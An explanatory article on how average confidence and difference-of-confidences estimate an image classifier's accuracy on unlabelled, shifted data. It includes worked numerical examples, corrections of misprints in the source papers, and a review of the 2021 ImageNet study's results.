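# Average confidence and difference of confidences as estimates of a classifier's accuracy under distribution shift

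## What is being estimated, and why might confidence reveal it?

Average confidence (AC) and difference of confidences (DoC) estimate how often a classifier is right on new, unlabelled data. A classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that sorts inputs such as photographs or product reviews into a fixed set of classes. Along with each answer, it outputs a probability for that answer. AC takes the mean of these probabilities over the new data and uses it as the accuracy estimate. DoC is the fall in mean confidence from familiar data to new data. Its accuracy estimate is the accuracy measured on the familiar data minus either this fall or a drop in accuracy predicted from it.

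A classifier's accuracy needs to be estimated again whenever the data it is used on differ from its training data. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who wants to run an X-ray classifier on images from a new hospital. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in magnetic resonance imaging, where scanning protocols vary between hospitals and a local hospital may have no expert annotations to check against. Labelling a sample of the new images would give a direct estimate of accuracy, but it takes money and expert time, and the sample becomes out of date if the data keep changing.

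Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, define the problem as estimating a fixed classifier's target accuracy, the fraction of inputs from a new distribution (the target) that it classifies correctly. The estimate uses unlabelled target inputs and labelled examples from the distribution on which the classifier was trained (the source). These labelled examples were not used in training, and the classifier is not retrained or adapted. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *MANO*, call this task "unsupervised accuracy estimation". Even a good estimate of accuracy gives limited information about a classifier because, as Li and colleagues point out, one that puts every input in the most common class can approach 100% accuracy if the other classes are rare enough.

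These ingredients alone do not determine the classifier's accuracy on the target. Two online forums could have identical comments, but one forum's moderators might count as abusive what the other's let pass. A classifier of abusive comments would then have a different accuracy on each forum, yet any method that uses only the comments would return the same estimate for both. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that no method can identify the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target without some assumption about how labels relate to inputs there. Average confidence relies on the assumption that the classifier's probabilities can be taken at face value on the target.

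### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a neural network classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if a three-class network gives a photograph the logits 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.11. Their sum is about 11.21, so the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence is the largest probability, 0.66. Confidence is also called the maximum softmax probability.

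The exponential makes confidence sensitive to small changes in the logits. If the cat logit rises from 2.0 to 3.0 while the other two stay the same, the prediction remains "cat" but the confidence goes from 0.66 to 0.84. The softmax guarantees only that the outputs are positive and sum to one. It doesn't ensure that the network is right on 84% of the photographs to which it gives 0.84, so that has to be checked empirically.

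### When mean confidence equals accuracy

A classifier whose confidences do behave like frequencies is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate the idea with 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration demands this at every level of confidence:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

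The link to accuracy then takes two lines, with E standing for the mean over the distribution:

accuracy = P(prediction correct) = E[ P(prediction correct | confidence) ]

= E[ confidence ].

The first line groups the inputs by confidence and averages the groups' hit rates. The second uses calibration to replace each group's hit rate with its confidence. The final expression can be computed without labels, and this derivation is the whole theoretical case for average confidence. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) describes average confidence as the model's internal estimate of its accuracy.

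The identity can hold without full calibration. For example, a classifier might assign confidence 0.9 to half its inputs and get 80% of them right, and assign 0.6 to the other half and get 70% right. It is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second by the same amount, so average confidence and accuracy are both 75%. Average confidence is exact whenever the confidence gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy on the same data, is zero.

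However, this kind of match can break when the mix of inputs changes. If nine in ten inputs are of the first sort and nothing else changes, mean confidence rises to 87% but accuracy rises only to 79%. The two now differ by 8 points, even though accuracy at each confidence level is unchanged.

Full calibration on the source would have held under that particular change, but it does not hold under every change. The probability in the definition is taken over inputs and labels drawn from some distribution, so a classifier is calibrated only with respect to a particular distribution. Suppose that a network assigns confidence 0.8 to each of 100 source images and gets 80 right, then assigns 0.8 to each of 100 target images and gets 60 right. It is calibrated on the source but overconfident by 20 percentage points on the target, even though its confidences are the same on both.

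A classifier calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another. Guo and colleagues assume, for the correction methods they test, that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. Garg and colleagues, relying on earlier measurements, write that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on an unseen domain. In *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, Li and Hoiem (2018) trained a gender classifier on faces aged 18 to 59. Among its predictions with at least 99% confidence, errors were 12 times as likely on faces outside that age range as on faces within it. They suggest this happens because training constrains a network's outputs only where there are training inputs, so its outputs elsewhere can be anything.

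*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) relies on the same condition for monitoring safety classifiers in operation. A second model, called a probe, scores how likely each of the classifier's verdicts is to be correct. The paper proves that the probe's mean score is an unbiased estimate of the rate of correct verdicts, provided that the probe is calibrated to current traffic. It also notes that drift in the traffic erodes this calibration, so the operator has to assume that the probe stays calibrated between refits.

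### Where the measure came from

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the maximum softmax probability on each input for detection. A low value would flag an input that the classifier had probably got wrong, or one that came from a different distribution. Later papers often trace average confidence to this work, which gives it too much credit. Xie and colleagues, for instance, list the method as "ConfScore" and credit Hendrycks and Gimpel with using the average maximum softmax probability to estimate test accuracy.

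It worked well for that purpose. They scored it by the chance that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, which is 50% for a useless detector and 100% for a perfect one. It scored 93% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, and 87% on the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It scored 95% at telling correctly classified CIFAR-10 images from unrelated photographs of scenes. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the method as a general-purpose baseline that was not trivial to beat.

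Success at detection is little evidence that average confidence estimates accuracy well, because detection uses only the order of the confidences. Squaring every confidence preserves the order, so the detector performs exactly as before, but the mean of 0.9 and 0.6 falls from 0.75 to about 0.59. An accuracy estimate depends on the level of the confidences, and Hendrycks and Gimpel were openly sceptical of that level. They fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found a mean confidence of 91%. The mean was 86% on real digits that the classifier got wrong, and 80% on misclassified CIFAR-10 images. They concluded that softmax probabilities are "not directly useful as confidence estimates". They reported these averages to show this flaw and never offered one as an estimate of accuracy.

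High average confidence on noise is stronger evidence than high average confidence on errors against using the level of confidence as an estimate of accuracy. High confidence on errors is compatible with perfect calibration. For example, a classifier that gives 0.8 to every input and is right 80% of the time also has a mean confidence of 0.8 on its mistakes. The noise result is harder to explain away, because the images contained no digit to recognise. But without a digit to recognise, the classifier also has no accuracy on noise, so we cannot use the result to estimate how far average confidence would be from accuracy on shifted images that do have a right answer.

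Other researchers took the step from detection to estimation. Li and colleagues cite Elsahar and Gallé (2019) among the earlier users of mean confidence as an accuracy estimate. *Learning Prediction Intervals for Model Performance* (2020) applied the idea to data from systems in production, after recalibrating the confidences on labelled test data. Averaging the recalibrated confidences gave better estimates than judging each prediction right or wrong and counting those judged right. Guillory and colleagues used plain average confidence as the baseline in their 2021 study and proposed difference of confidences as an improvement.

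### The test datasets and the yardstick

Researchers check an estimate on targets whose labels they have but withhold from the estimator. Most targets in this literature derive from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. Guillory and colleagues distinguish synthetic shifts (here corruption shifts), which a program makes by altering images, from natural shifts, which come from how people collected the data.

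Two of the datasets contain corrupted images. ImageNet-C applies blur, noise, fog, JPEG compression and similar corruptions to ImageNet images at five intensities, and CIFAR-10-C does the same to CIFAR-10 images.

The natural shifts are more varied. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set that follows the original collection procedure as closely as possible, and it comes in three versions that differ in how the images were selected. ImageNet-Vid-Robust consists of video frames and covers 30 classes. ImageNet-Rendition, or ImageNet-R, contains artistic renditions of objects from 200 classes, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that were selected, using a classifier's predictions, to make ImageNet classifiers fail, so Guillory and colleagues report it separately.

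Two further collections cover other kinds of shift. WILDS gathers shifts from real applications, with data such as satellite images, microscope images of cells, product reviews and online comments. BREEDS merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones and then tests networks on subtypes of these classes that were absent from training.

The usual measure of error is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy over the target datasets. If the estimates for three targets are 80%, 70% and 60% and the true accuracies are 74%, 72% and 50%, the errors are 6, 2 and 10 percentage points and the MAE is 6. MAE ignores whether an estimate is too high or too low. Here two estimates are too high and one is too low, but the MAE would be the same if all three were too high by the same amounts, and that difference matters to someone deciding whether to deploy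 a classifier. MAE can also hide one large error when the others are small.

An MAE is hard to interpret without a baseline. The natural one is the estimate of a user who ignores the shift and assumes that accuracy on the target will equal accuracy on the source. The error of this no-drop baseline is the size of the accuracy drop. Guillory and colleagues computed this error for twelve ImageNet networks. Where a target covers only some of ImageNet's classes, they measured source accuracy on those classes alone, so that differences in class difficulty would not be counted as an effect of the shift.

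| Targets | No-drop error, mean of twelve networks (points) | Lowest and highest network (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts, without ImageNet-A | 23 | 20 to 26 |
| Corruption shifts | 33 | 20 to 42 |
| ImageNet-A | 87 | 74 to 92 |

The networks date from 2021 or earlier and range from AlexNet to large residual networks. The choice of network made little difference on natural shifts but mattered more on corruptions, where the network with the lowest error was trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, two methods that deliberately distort the training images. An estimate that misses by 20 points on the natural shifts would be hardly better than assuming that nothing had changed.

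## How are the two estimates computed?

The calculations in this section use an invented image classifier. On held-out source images, its accuracy is 76% and its mean confidence is 80%. Its owner then runs it on two unlabeled sets of new images, and can compute its mean confidence on each set but not its accuracy. On blurred images, a corruption shift, accuracy is 50% and mean confidence is 62%. On sketches, a natural shift, accuracy is 30% and mean confidence is 54%. The no-drop baseline would give 76% for both sets, which is 26 points too high for the blurred images and 46 points too high for the sketches.

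### Average confidence

Written as a formula, AC is

AC estimate = (1/n) × sum of the largest softmax probability over the n target inputs.

Computing average confidence takes one pass over the target data and needs no labels, source data or settings to tune. The estimated accuracies are 62% for the blurred images and 54% for the sketches. Some authors write the same estimate as an error rate. For example, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, average one minus the largest probability, which gives estimated error rates of 38% and 46% here.

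The error of AC follows directly from the definition of the confidence gap:

error of AC = target average confidence − target accuracy = target confidence gap.

AC is therefore 12 points too high on the blurred images and 24 points too high on the sketches. It overestimates accuracy when the classifier is overconfident on the target on average, and underestimates it when the classifier is underconfident. The error does not depend directly on how far accuracy drops. If accuracy fell by 40 points and mean confidence fell to the same level, AC would still be exact.

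AC also has a lower limit of 1/K, because the largest of K probabilities that sum to one is at least 1/K. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, this limit is 0.1% and has no practical effect. But for a classifier with two classes, such as a radar detector that decides whether an echo contains a target, the limit is 50%. If the detector's accuracy fell to 40%, AC would overestimate it by at least 10 points.

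Chance contributes little to these errors when the target set is large. Confidences lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, and the standard error of their mean over 10,000 independently drawn inputs is at most half a point. The owner could not remove a gap of 12 or 24 points by collecting more images of the same kind.

### The direct DoC estimate

AC makes no use of the labelled source data, which show that this classifier's mean confidence was already 4 points above its accuracy before any shift. The direct DoC estimate, which subtracts the fall in mean confidence itself from source accuracy, does use them:

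DoC = source average confidence − target average confidence

direct DoC estimate = source accuracy − DoC.

On the blurred images, DoC is 80 − 62 = 18 points and the estimate is 76 − 18 = 58%. On the sketches, DoC is 26 points and the estimate is 50%. The method assumes that each point of lost confidence corresponds to one point of lost accuracy.

DoC uses held-out source images because networks are usually more accurate and more confident on their training images than on new ones. If the source images came from the training set, the difference in confidence would reflect both this gap and the shift.

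Substituting the definitions gives the error:

error of the direct estimate = (source accuracy − source average confidence + target average confidence) − target accuracy

= (target average confidence − target accuracy) − (source average confidence − source accuracy)

= target confidence gap − source confidence gap.

The direct estimate is 12 − 4 = 8 points too high for the blurred images and 24 − 4 = 20 points too high for the sketches. It is too high when the gap between mean confidence and accuracy widens from source to target, exact when the gap stays the same, however large it is, and too low when the gap narrows, even if the classifier is still overconfident. For example, if mean confidence on the blurred images had been 52%, the gap there would have been 2 points, and the direct estimate would have been 48%, 2 points below the true accuracy of 50%.

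The direct estimate equals AC minus the source confidence gap, so for this classifier it is always AC minus 4 points. Both methods therefore rank targets in the same order and give the same difference in estimated accuracy between any two. If mean confidence equals accuracy on source, the two estimates are identical. The amount subtracted can vary across targets that cover different sets of classes, because the source gap then has to be measured on different classes.

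Subtracting the source gap usually improves the estimate for an overconfident classifier, but it can make it worse. When the classifier is overconfident on the target, the direct estimate is closer to the truth than AC only if the source gap is positive and less than twice the target gap. Suppose the classifier had been underconfident on source, with accuracy 76% and mean confidence 73%, and its results on the blurred images were the same. AC would still be 12 points too high. DoC would be only 11 points, so the direct estimate would be 65%, which is 15 points too high.

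### The fitted DoC estimate

On the blurred images, confidence fell by 18 points but accuracy fell by 26. The fitted DoC estimate replaces the one-for-one exchange with a rate measured on data. It needs shifted datasets that have labels, in addition to the source data and the unlabelled target. Guillory and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Choose a collection of labelled shifted datasets.
2. On each one, compute DoC and the accuracy drop, which is source accuracy minus accuracy on that dataset.
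3. Fit a line that predicts the accuracy drop from DoC, separately for each classifier.
4. Compute DoC on the unlabelled target, read the predicted drop off the line, and subtract it from source accuracy.

The first step can be done without new annotation, because a program can blur or darken labelled source images, and each altered image keeps the label of its original.

The line in the third step has the form

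predicted drop = intercept + slope × DoC.

Least squares chooses the intercept and slope that make the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual drops as small as possible. The solution is

slope = sum of (DoC − mean DoC) × (drop − mean drop) ÷ sum of (DoC − mean DoC)²

intercept = mean drop − slope × mean DoC,

where the sums and means run over the labelled shifted datasets. The final estimate is

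fitted DoC estimate = source accuracy − (intercept + slope × DoC on the target).

Setting the intercept to 0 and the slope to 1 gives back the direct estimate.

For their main results, Guillory and colleagues fitted the line on eleven of the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Four were digital alterations such as JPEG compression and pixelation, three were kinds of noise, and four imitated weather or lighting, such as fog and brightness. They used all five intensities, which makes 55 points per line if each corruption at each intensity counts as one dataset. They tested the line on eight other corruptions, including all the blurs. They always put similar shifts in the same group, because a line fitted on one kind of blur and tested on another would appear more accurate than it would be on an unfamiliar shift.

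They also tried swapping the two groups of corruptions, and fitting the line on the six natural datasets. When they replaced the line with a small three-layer neural network, the results followed the same pattern. Garg and colleagues instead fitted their line by repeated medians, a method that uses the slopes between pairs of points and in which a few unusual datasets cannot change the line much.

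The four steps can also be applied to measures other than confidence. Guillory and colleagues used several other measures of the difference between source and target in the same regression. One was the distance between the network's average internal activations on the two datasets. Another was the change in average entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are and uses all of them, whereas DoC uses only the largest.

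Suppose the owner in the invented example obtains labels for the blurred images and uses them to estimate accuracy on the sketches. With a single labelled dataset and no intercept, the slope is 26/18, or about 1.44. DoC on the sketches is 26 points, so the predicted drop is 26 × 1.44, or about 38 points. The estimated accuracy is also about 38%, which is about 8 points above the true accuracy of 30%.

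| | Source | Blurred images | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 76 | 50 | 30 |
| Mean confidence (%) | 80 | 62 | 54 |
| Confidence gap (points) | +4 | +12 | +24 |
| DoC (points) | – | 18 | 26 |
| Accuracy drop (points) | – | 26 | 46 |
| No-drop estimate, with error | – | 76 (+26) | 76 (+46) |
| AC estimate, with error | – | 62 (+12) | 54 (+24) |
| Direct DoC estimate, with error | – | 58 (+8) | 50 (+20) |
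| Fitted DoC estimate, with error | – | used for the fit | 38 (+8) |

A real fit uses many datasets and an intercept. Suppose the owner also has labels for a set of slightly noisy images, on which accuracy is 70% and mean confidence is 77%. DoC on this set is 3 points and the accuracy drop is 6 points. The line through the two labelled datasets has a slope of 1.33 and an intercept of 2 points. It predicts a drop of about 37 points on the sketches, so the estimate becomes 39%. On fresh source images, where there is no shift, DoC would be about zero, but the intercept would still make the line predict a drop of 2 points and give an estimate of 74% instead of 76%.

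The error of the fitted estimate is the part of the drop that the line misses:

error of the fitted estimate = (source accuracy − predicted drop) − target accuracy = true drop − predicted drop.

It is too high when the line predicts too small a drop and too low when the line predicts too large a one. The confidence gaps show what the line has to capture, because the definitions also imply that

accuracy drop = DoC + (target confidence gap − source confidence gap).

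On the sketches, accuracy fell by 26 + 20 = 46 points. A slope above 1 therefore means that the gap widens as confidence falls. On the blurred images, the gap widened by 8 points while confidence fell by 18, a rate of 0.44 points per point of confidence. On the sketches, it widened by 20 points while confidence fell by 26, a rate of 0.77. The fitted estimate is too high on the sketches because the owner measured the rate on a shift where the gap widened less per point of confidence. Measurements are needed to show whether slopes carry over from one kind of shift to another in practice. Garg and colleagues also object that choosing suitable labelled datasets requires knowledge of the coming shift that the user may not have.

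A straight line can also produce impossible accuracies, since source accuracy minus the predicted drop can fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Guillory and colleagues evidently did not clip such values, because one of the other measures they used in the regression had an MAE of 111 points on ImageNet-A, and the error cannot exceed 100 points if every estimate is between 0 and 100%. The direct estimate can also fall outside this range, but by no more than the source confidence gap. Users of either method can replace a negative estimate with zero, but an estimate far outside the range is also a sign that the line does not fit the target.

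### When the target contains only some of the classes

The formulas so far assume that the source and target contain the same classes. For targets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which contain only some of ImageNet's classes, Guillory and colleagues make two changes.

The first is to measure source average confidence only on source images from the shared classes, as with source accuracy in the no-drop baseline. Suppose the invented classifier is right on 76% of all source images but on 85% of those from the 200 classes in the target. If the target images were otherwise like the source images, accuracy on them would also be 85%, so an estimate that started from 76% would begin 9 points too low.

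The second change is to define confidence, for both source and target images, as the largest probability among the shared classes, even if a class outside them has a larger one. For example, if a network gives an image probability 0.5 of belonging to a class that the target does not contain, 0.3 for one shared class, and 0.2 in total for the other shared classes, the confidence is 0.3.

The printed formula does not rescale the shared classes' probabilities to sum to one. Rescaling would divide 0.3 by 0.5 and give 0.6, the probability implied by the network's outputs once the absent classes are ruled out. The choice can change AC considerably, but it affects DoC less if it raises the source and target averages by similar amounts. Anyone who reimplements the method has to choose one version and apply it to both datasets.

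Both changes require the user to know which classes occur in the target. Benchmark makers know this, but someone who has only unlabelled images may not.

### Names and misprints

The name "DoC" refers to different things in different papers. Guillory and colleagues use it for both the difference in mean confidence and the accuracy estimate they obtain from that difference by regression. They call the estimate without regression "DoC-Feat". Garg and colleagues test this estimate but label it "DOC", noting that it is the earlier paper's DOC-Feat. They leave the regression out of their main comparison because that comparison assumes the user has labelled data only from the source. Where they do add a regression, they write "DOC (w/ fit)".

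*Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (Kim, Sun and colleagues, 2023) keeps the more precise label "DOC-feat". It compares this method with average confidence and others on classifiers that adjust themselves to unlabelled target data. Most later papers test the direct estimate, often calling it just "DoC". A large error reported for "DoC" in such a paper is therefore evidence about the direct estimate, but little evidence about the fitted one.

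Two misprints can also mislead anyone who implements the methods from the papers. Garg and colleagues present their AC and DOC formulas as estimates of error, but the AC formula is mean confidence, which estimates accuracy. Their DOC formula adds target confidence minus source confidence to the source error, so the estimated error goes down as target confidence falls. For the blurred images, it gives 24 + 62 − 80 = 6% error, or 94% accuracy.

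The slip is probably only in the text. Using mean confidence as an estimate of the error rate would be off by tens of percentage points for any classifier that is mostly right and mostly confident, but Garg and colleagues report average estimation errors as small as 2.3 points for DOC.

Guillory and colleagues' paper has a sign error. They define the accuracy drop as source accuracy minus target accuracy, but then write that the predicted drop should be added to source accuracy. With the direct estimate's drop of 18 points, this would also give 94% accuracy on the blurred images. Correctly subtracting the drop from source accuracy gives 58% accuracy, and adding it to the source error gives the equivalent 24 + 18 = 42% error.

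## What did the original ImageNet study find?

The image classifiers in Guillory and colleagues' study (2021) are now old, but researchers still use its methods as baselines. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) and Zang and colleagues, for example, test their own methods against AC and the direct DoC estimate. The 2021 study ran AC, the direct estimate and the fitted estimate on the same networks and targets, so its results show what each refinement adds.

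### The design

The study covers twelve networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, five ResNets with 18 to 152 layers, two variants of the 101-layer ResNet, and three networks trained with AugMix, DeepAugment or both. Guillory and colleagues fitted each network's line on eleven corruptions, then tested it on the other eight, on six natural datasets and on ImageNet-A.

The researchers cared most about the test on natural datasets. Fitting a line to corrupted images requires no new annotation, but the line is useful only if the relation between confidence and accuracy under noise and fog also holds for video frames and sketches.

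The six natural datasets come from only four separate efforts to collect images, because three of them are versions of ImageNet-V2.

### Average errors

The table gives the MAE of each estimate in percentage points, averaged over the twelve networks.

| Estimate | Held-out corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-drop baseline | 32.8 | 23.4 | 86.5 |
| AC | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
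| Direct DoC | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Fitted DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |

AC removes most of the error that comes from assuming no drop in accuracy, on both corruptions and natural shifts, so the networks' confidence does fall when their accuracy falls. The further gain from DoC depends on the kind of shift. The direct estimate cuts AC's error by 43% on the held-out corruptions and by 17% on natural shifts. The regression takes off another 0.4 points on the corruptions and 2.2 points on natural shifts.

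The direct estimate is AC minus the source confidence gap, so its improvement over AC depends on the size of that gap. On corruptions, the gap was a large part of AC's error.

On source images from ImageNet-A's 200 classes, the networks' mean confidence was only about 0.2 points above their accuracy. The networks were right on so few ImageNet-A images that AC's large errors must all have been overestimates, so the fall in MAE from 47.6 to 47.4 equals the average source gap. The gap may also have been small for the natural datasets that cover only some of ImageNet's classes, which would help to explain why the direct estimate reduced MAE so little there.

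The averages also suggest why the regression reduced the error on natural shifts but did not remove it. The direct estimate's error is the accuracy drop minus DoC, and nearly all the accuracy estimates on natural shifts were too high, so mean confidence must have fallen by about 23.4 − 7.2 = 16 points while accuracy fell by 23. That is about 1.4 points of accuracy for each point of confidence, compared with at most 1.2 on the eleven corruptions used for the fit. A line fitted to those corruptions allows for some extra loss of accuracy, but less than the natural shifts caused.

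These averages are quite uncertain. For natural shifts, Guillory and colleagues give intervals of ±1.9 points for AC, ±1.6 for the direct estimate and ±1.0 for the fitted one, and the first two intervals overlap heavily. The widths are roughly what the spread among twelve networks would produce, so they seem to reflect uncertainty from the choice of networks but not from the choice of datasets. Four collections of natural images are a small sample of the shifts that a classifier might encounter.

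### The 46% reduction

Guillory and colleagues claim in their abstract that DoC reduces error by more than 46% on several realistic datasets, but they report two different values for AC's error on natural shifts. The value is 9.2 points in their text and 8.7 in their full table of results. DoC's error is 5.0 points, which is a reduction of 46% from the first value and 43% from the second.

The text and the table otherwise agree to within about a tenth of a point, so rounding cannot explain the difference. In the table, 9.2 is AC's error on the eleven corruptions used for fitting, so someone may have copied it from the wrong column. However, 8.7 is the only MAE in the table without a standard deviation, so it could be the mistaken entry. The fitted estimate is much more accurate than AC with either value.

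### Easy and hard datasets

AC's error varied widely among the natural datasets. It was below 5 points on the video frames and on the "top images" version of ImageNet-V2, which consists of the photographs that annotators most readily matched to their class. It was much larger on renditions and sketches. Guillory and colleagues note that many of these images are not photographs, which may make the shift harder.

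The fitted estimate had roughly half of AC's error on each natural dataset, but its error on renditions and sketches was still larger than AC's error on any of the photographic datasets. Combined with the overall averages, this implies that on renditions and sketches AC was off by at least about 13 points, and the fitted estimate by at least about 7.

The 5.0-point average therefore overstates the error on new photographs of familiar objects and understates it on drawings. It also gives photographs a lot of weight, because four of the six datasets are photographic and three of those are versions of ImageNet-V2. If each of the four collections had counted once, the average errors of both AC and the fitted estimate would have been higher.

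Estimation errors also tended to grow with the size of the accuracy drop, which makes the estimates less useful as a warning of failure.

The fitted estimate beat AC on six of the eight held-out corruptions but did worse on defocus blur and Gaussian blur. The eleven corruptions used for fitting included no blurs, but that can't fully explain the two failures, because the fitted estimate beat AC on motion, glass and zoom blur. Guillory and colleagues do not identify the cause.

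AC may already have been nearly right on these two blurs. A regression line fitted to predict a drop in accuracy larger than the drop in confidence would then subtract too much. Whatever the cause, the two blurs show that regression can make an estimate worse on an unfamiliar shift, and a user without labels would not find out.

### Distances between source and target

Before this study, researchers had often measured how far a new dataset lies from the source by comparing a network's internal activations on the two. The activations in question are usually those of the layer just before the logits, where the network represents each image as a long list of numbers. If the target's activations lie far from the source's, it seems reasonable to expect a large drop in accuracy. Guillory and colleagues put several such measures through the same regression as DoC:

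- Maximum mean discrepancy, in the simple form used here, is the distance between the average activations on source and target.
- Fréchet distance adds a term for the difference in how the activations vary and how they vary together.
- A domain discriminator is a second, linear classifier that learns to tell source images from target images by their activations. Its score is either the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a random target image above a random source image, or the "A-proxy", which is 2 × (1 − 2 × its error rate). The A-proxy is 0 when the discriminator does no better than a coin toss and 2 when it makes no mistakes.

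The study also tested two other kinds of measure, the difference of average entropy and rotation prediction. In rotation prediction, a linear model learns to tell from the classifier's activations whether an image has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The linear model's accuracy on the target data is then used to predict the classifier's accuracy, on the assumption that a shift that reduces accuracy on this easier task also reduces it on classification.

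The next table gives the MAEs after regression on the eleven corruptions, with AC, which needs no regression, for comparison.

| Measure | Held-out corruptions | Natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoC | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.8 |
| Difference of average entropy | 4.5 | 7.5 | 52.4 |
| AC, no regression | 7.5 | 8.7 | 47.6 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 | 73.8 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 | 71.3 |
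| Rotation prediction | 9.4 | 11.5 | 66.5 |
| Discriminator, AUC | 4.2 | 20.7 | 94.0 |
| Discriminator, A-proxy | 5.2 | 33.5 | 110.9 |

On the held-out corruptions, the distances between activations do about as well as DoC, with Fréchet distance ahead by less than a tenth of a point. All of them beat AC. On natural shifts, the distances do worse than AC, even though AC uses no labelled shifted data. The A-proxy does 10 points worse there than assuming no drop in accuracy. Tests on corruptions alone would have given little reason to choose among these measures.

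The discriminators failed even though their scores correlated strongly with the accuracy drop on natural shifts. Only the measures based on confidence or entropy correlated more strongly. Correlation measures how closely the points follow some straight line, but the estimate is accurate only if they follow the particular line fitted on corruptions. For example, if the drop is 10 times a measure on corruptions and 30 times the same measure on natural shifts, the correlation is perfect on both, but the line fitted on corruptions predicts only a third of the natural drop.

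A likely reason for the mismatch is that a discriminator responds to any difference between two datasets, including differences that do not affect the classifier. It might distinguish video frames by their compression while the classifier still identifies the objects in them. Its score also cannot rise once the discriminator separates the two datasets perfectly, even if the classifier's accuracy falls further. Confidence is more directly connected to accuracy because it comes from the same probabilities that determine the prediction.

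When Guillory and colleagues pooled the results of all networks, Fréchet distance and maximum mean discrepancy appeared to be only weakly related to the accuracy drop. The correlations were much higher within a single network, ResNet-18. This supports their decision to fit a separate line for each network. It also means that, for these two measures, a user could not rely on a line fitted to someone else's classifier.

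Entropy is more similar to confidence, but the difference of entropy also performed worse than DoC. Its error on natural shifts was 2.5 points higher, even though entropy uses all of a network's probabilities and so might contain more information about the shift. The direct DoC estimate, which uses no regression, was slightly more accurate than the difference of entropy with a regression.

### A single network against an ensemble

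An ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. Earlier large-scale comparisons had found that ensembles gave the most trustworthy probabilities under distribution shift, so Guillory and colleagues asked whether using an ensemble's confidence would make DoC unnecessary. They built an ensemble from five ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers and used its average confidence as an accuracy estimate. They compared this estimate with DoC on ResNet-101 alone.

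The single network with DoC gave better estimates than the ensemble with AC, on both corruptions and natural shifts. It also needed much less compute, since the ensemble passes every image through five networks. Applying DoC to the ensemble improved its estimates too.

This comparison favours DoC in one respect, because the fitted estimate for ResNet-101 used labelled corrupted images and the ensemble's average confidence did not. The result shows that a regression on easily obtained labelled data can improve an accuracy estimate more than adding four networks can, but not that a single network's raw confidence is as good as an ensemble's. The ensemble was also unusual, since researchers more often train one architecture several times from different random starting points than combine networks of different sizes.

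### Why ImageNet-A defeats the estimates

All the estimates miss by nearly 40 points or more on ImageNet-A, and the way its makers chose the images explains much of this. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues set out to collect ordinary photographs that people recognise easily but classifiers get wrong. They picked 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be glaring, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, and left out classes that are easy to confuse, such as similar breeds of terrier. They then downloaded many candidate photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo.

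Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the photographs with two ResNet-50 networks, each of which classified ten crops of every photograph. They deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the mistakes varied, they allowed each particular confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx, at most 15 times on a shortlist. Finally, they hand-picked clear images that each showed a single class.

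Hendrycks and colleagues began with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The networks' filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they selected 80 of those by hand. The finished dataset has 7,500 images across all classes, and they estimate that people classify about 90% correctly.

After such a filter, a classifier's confidence no longer matches its accuracy, even if the classifier was perfectly calibrated beforehand. Suppose a classifier gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 images and is right on 800. If someone keeps only the 200 it got wrong, mean confidence is still 80% but accuracy is zero. AC is then 80 points too high, and the direct DoC estimate of the change in accuracy is zero.

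The filter used only ResNet-50s, but the resulting images were also hard for other networks. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of ImageNet-A correctly, VGG-19 2.1% and ResNet-152 6.1%. Ordinary classifiers usually reach 90% or more on standard ImageNet photographs of the same classes. Of the twelve networks Guillory and colleagues tested, ResNet-50 lost the most accuracy, 92 points, as expected given that ResNet-50s did the filtering.

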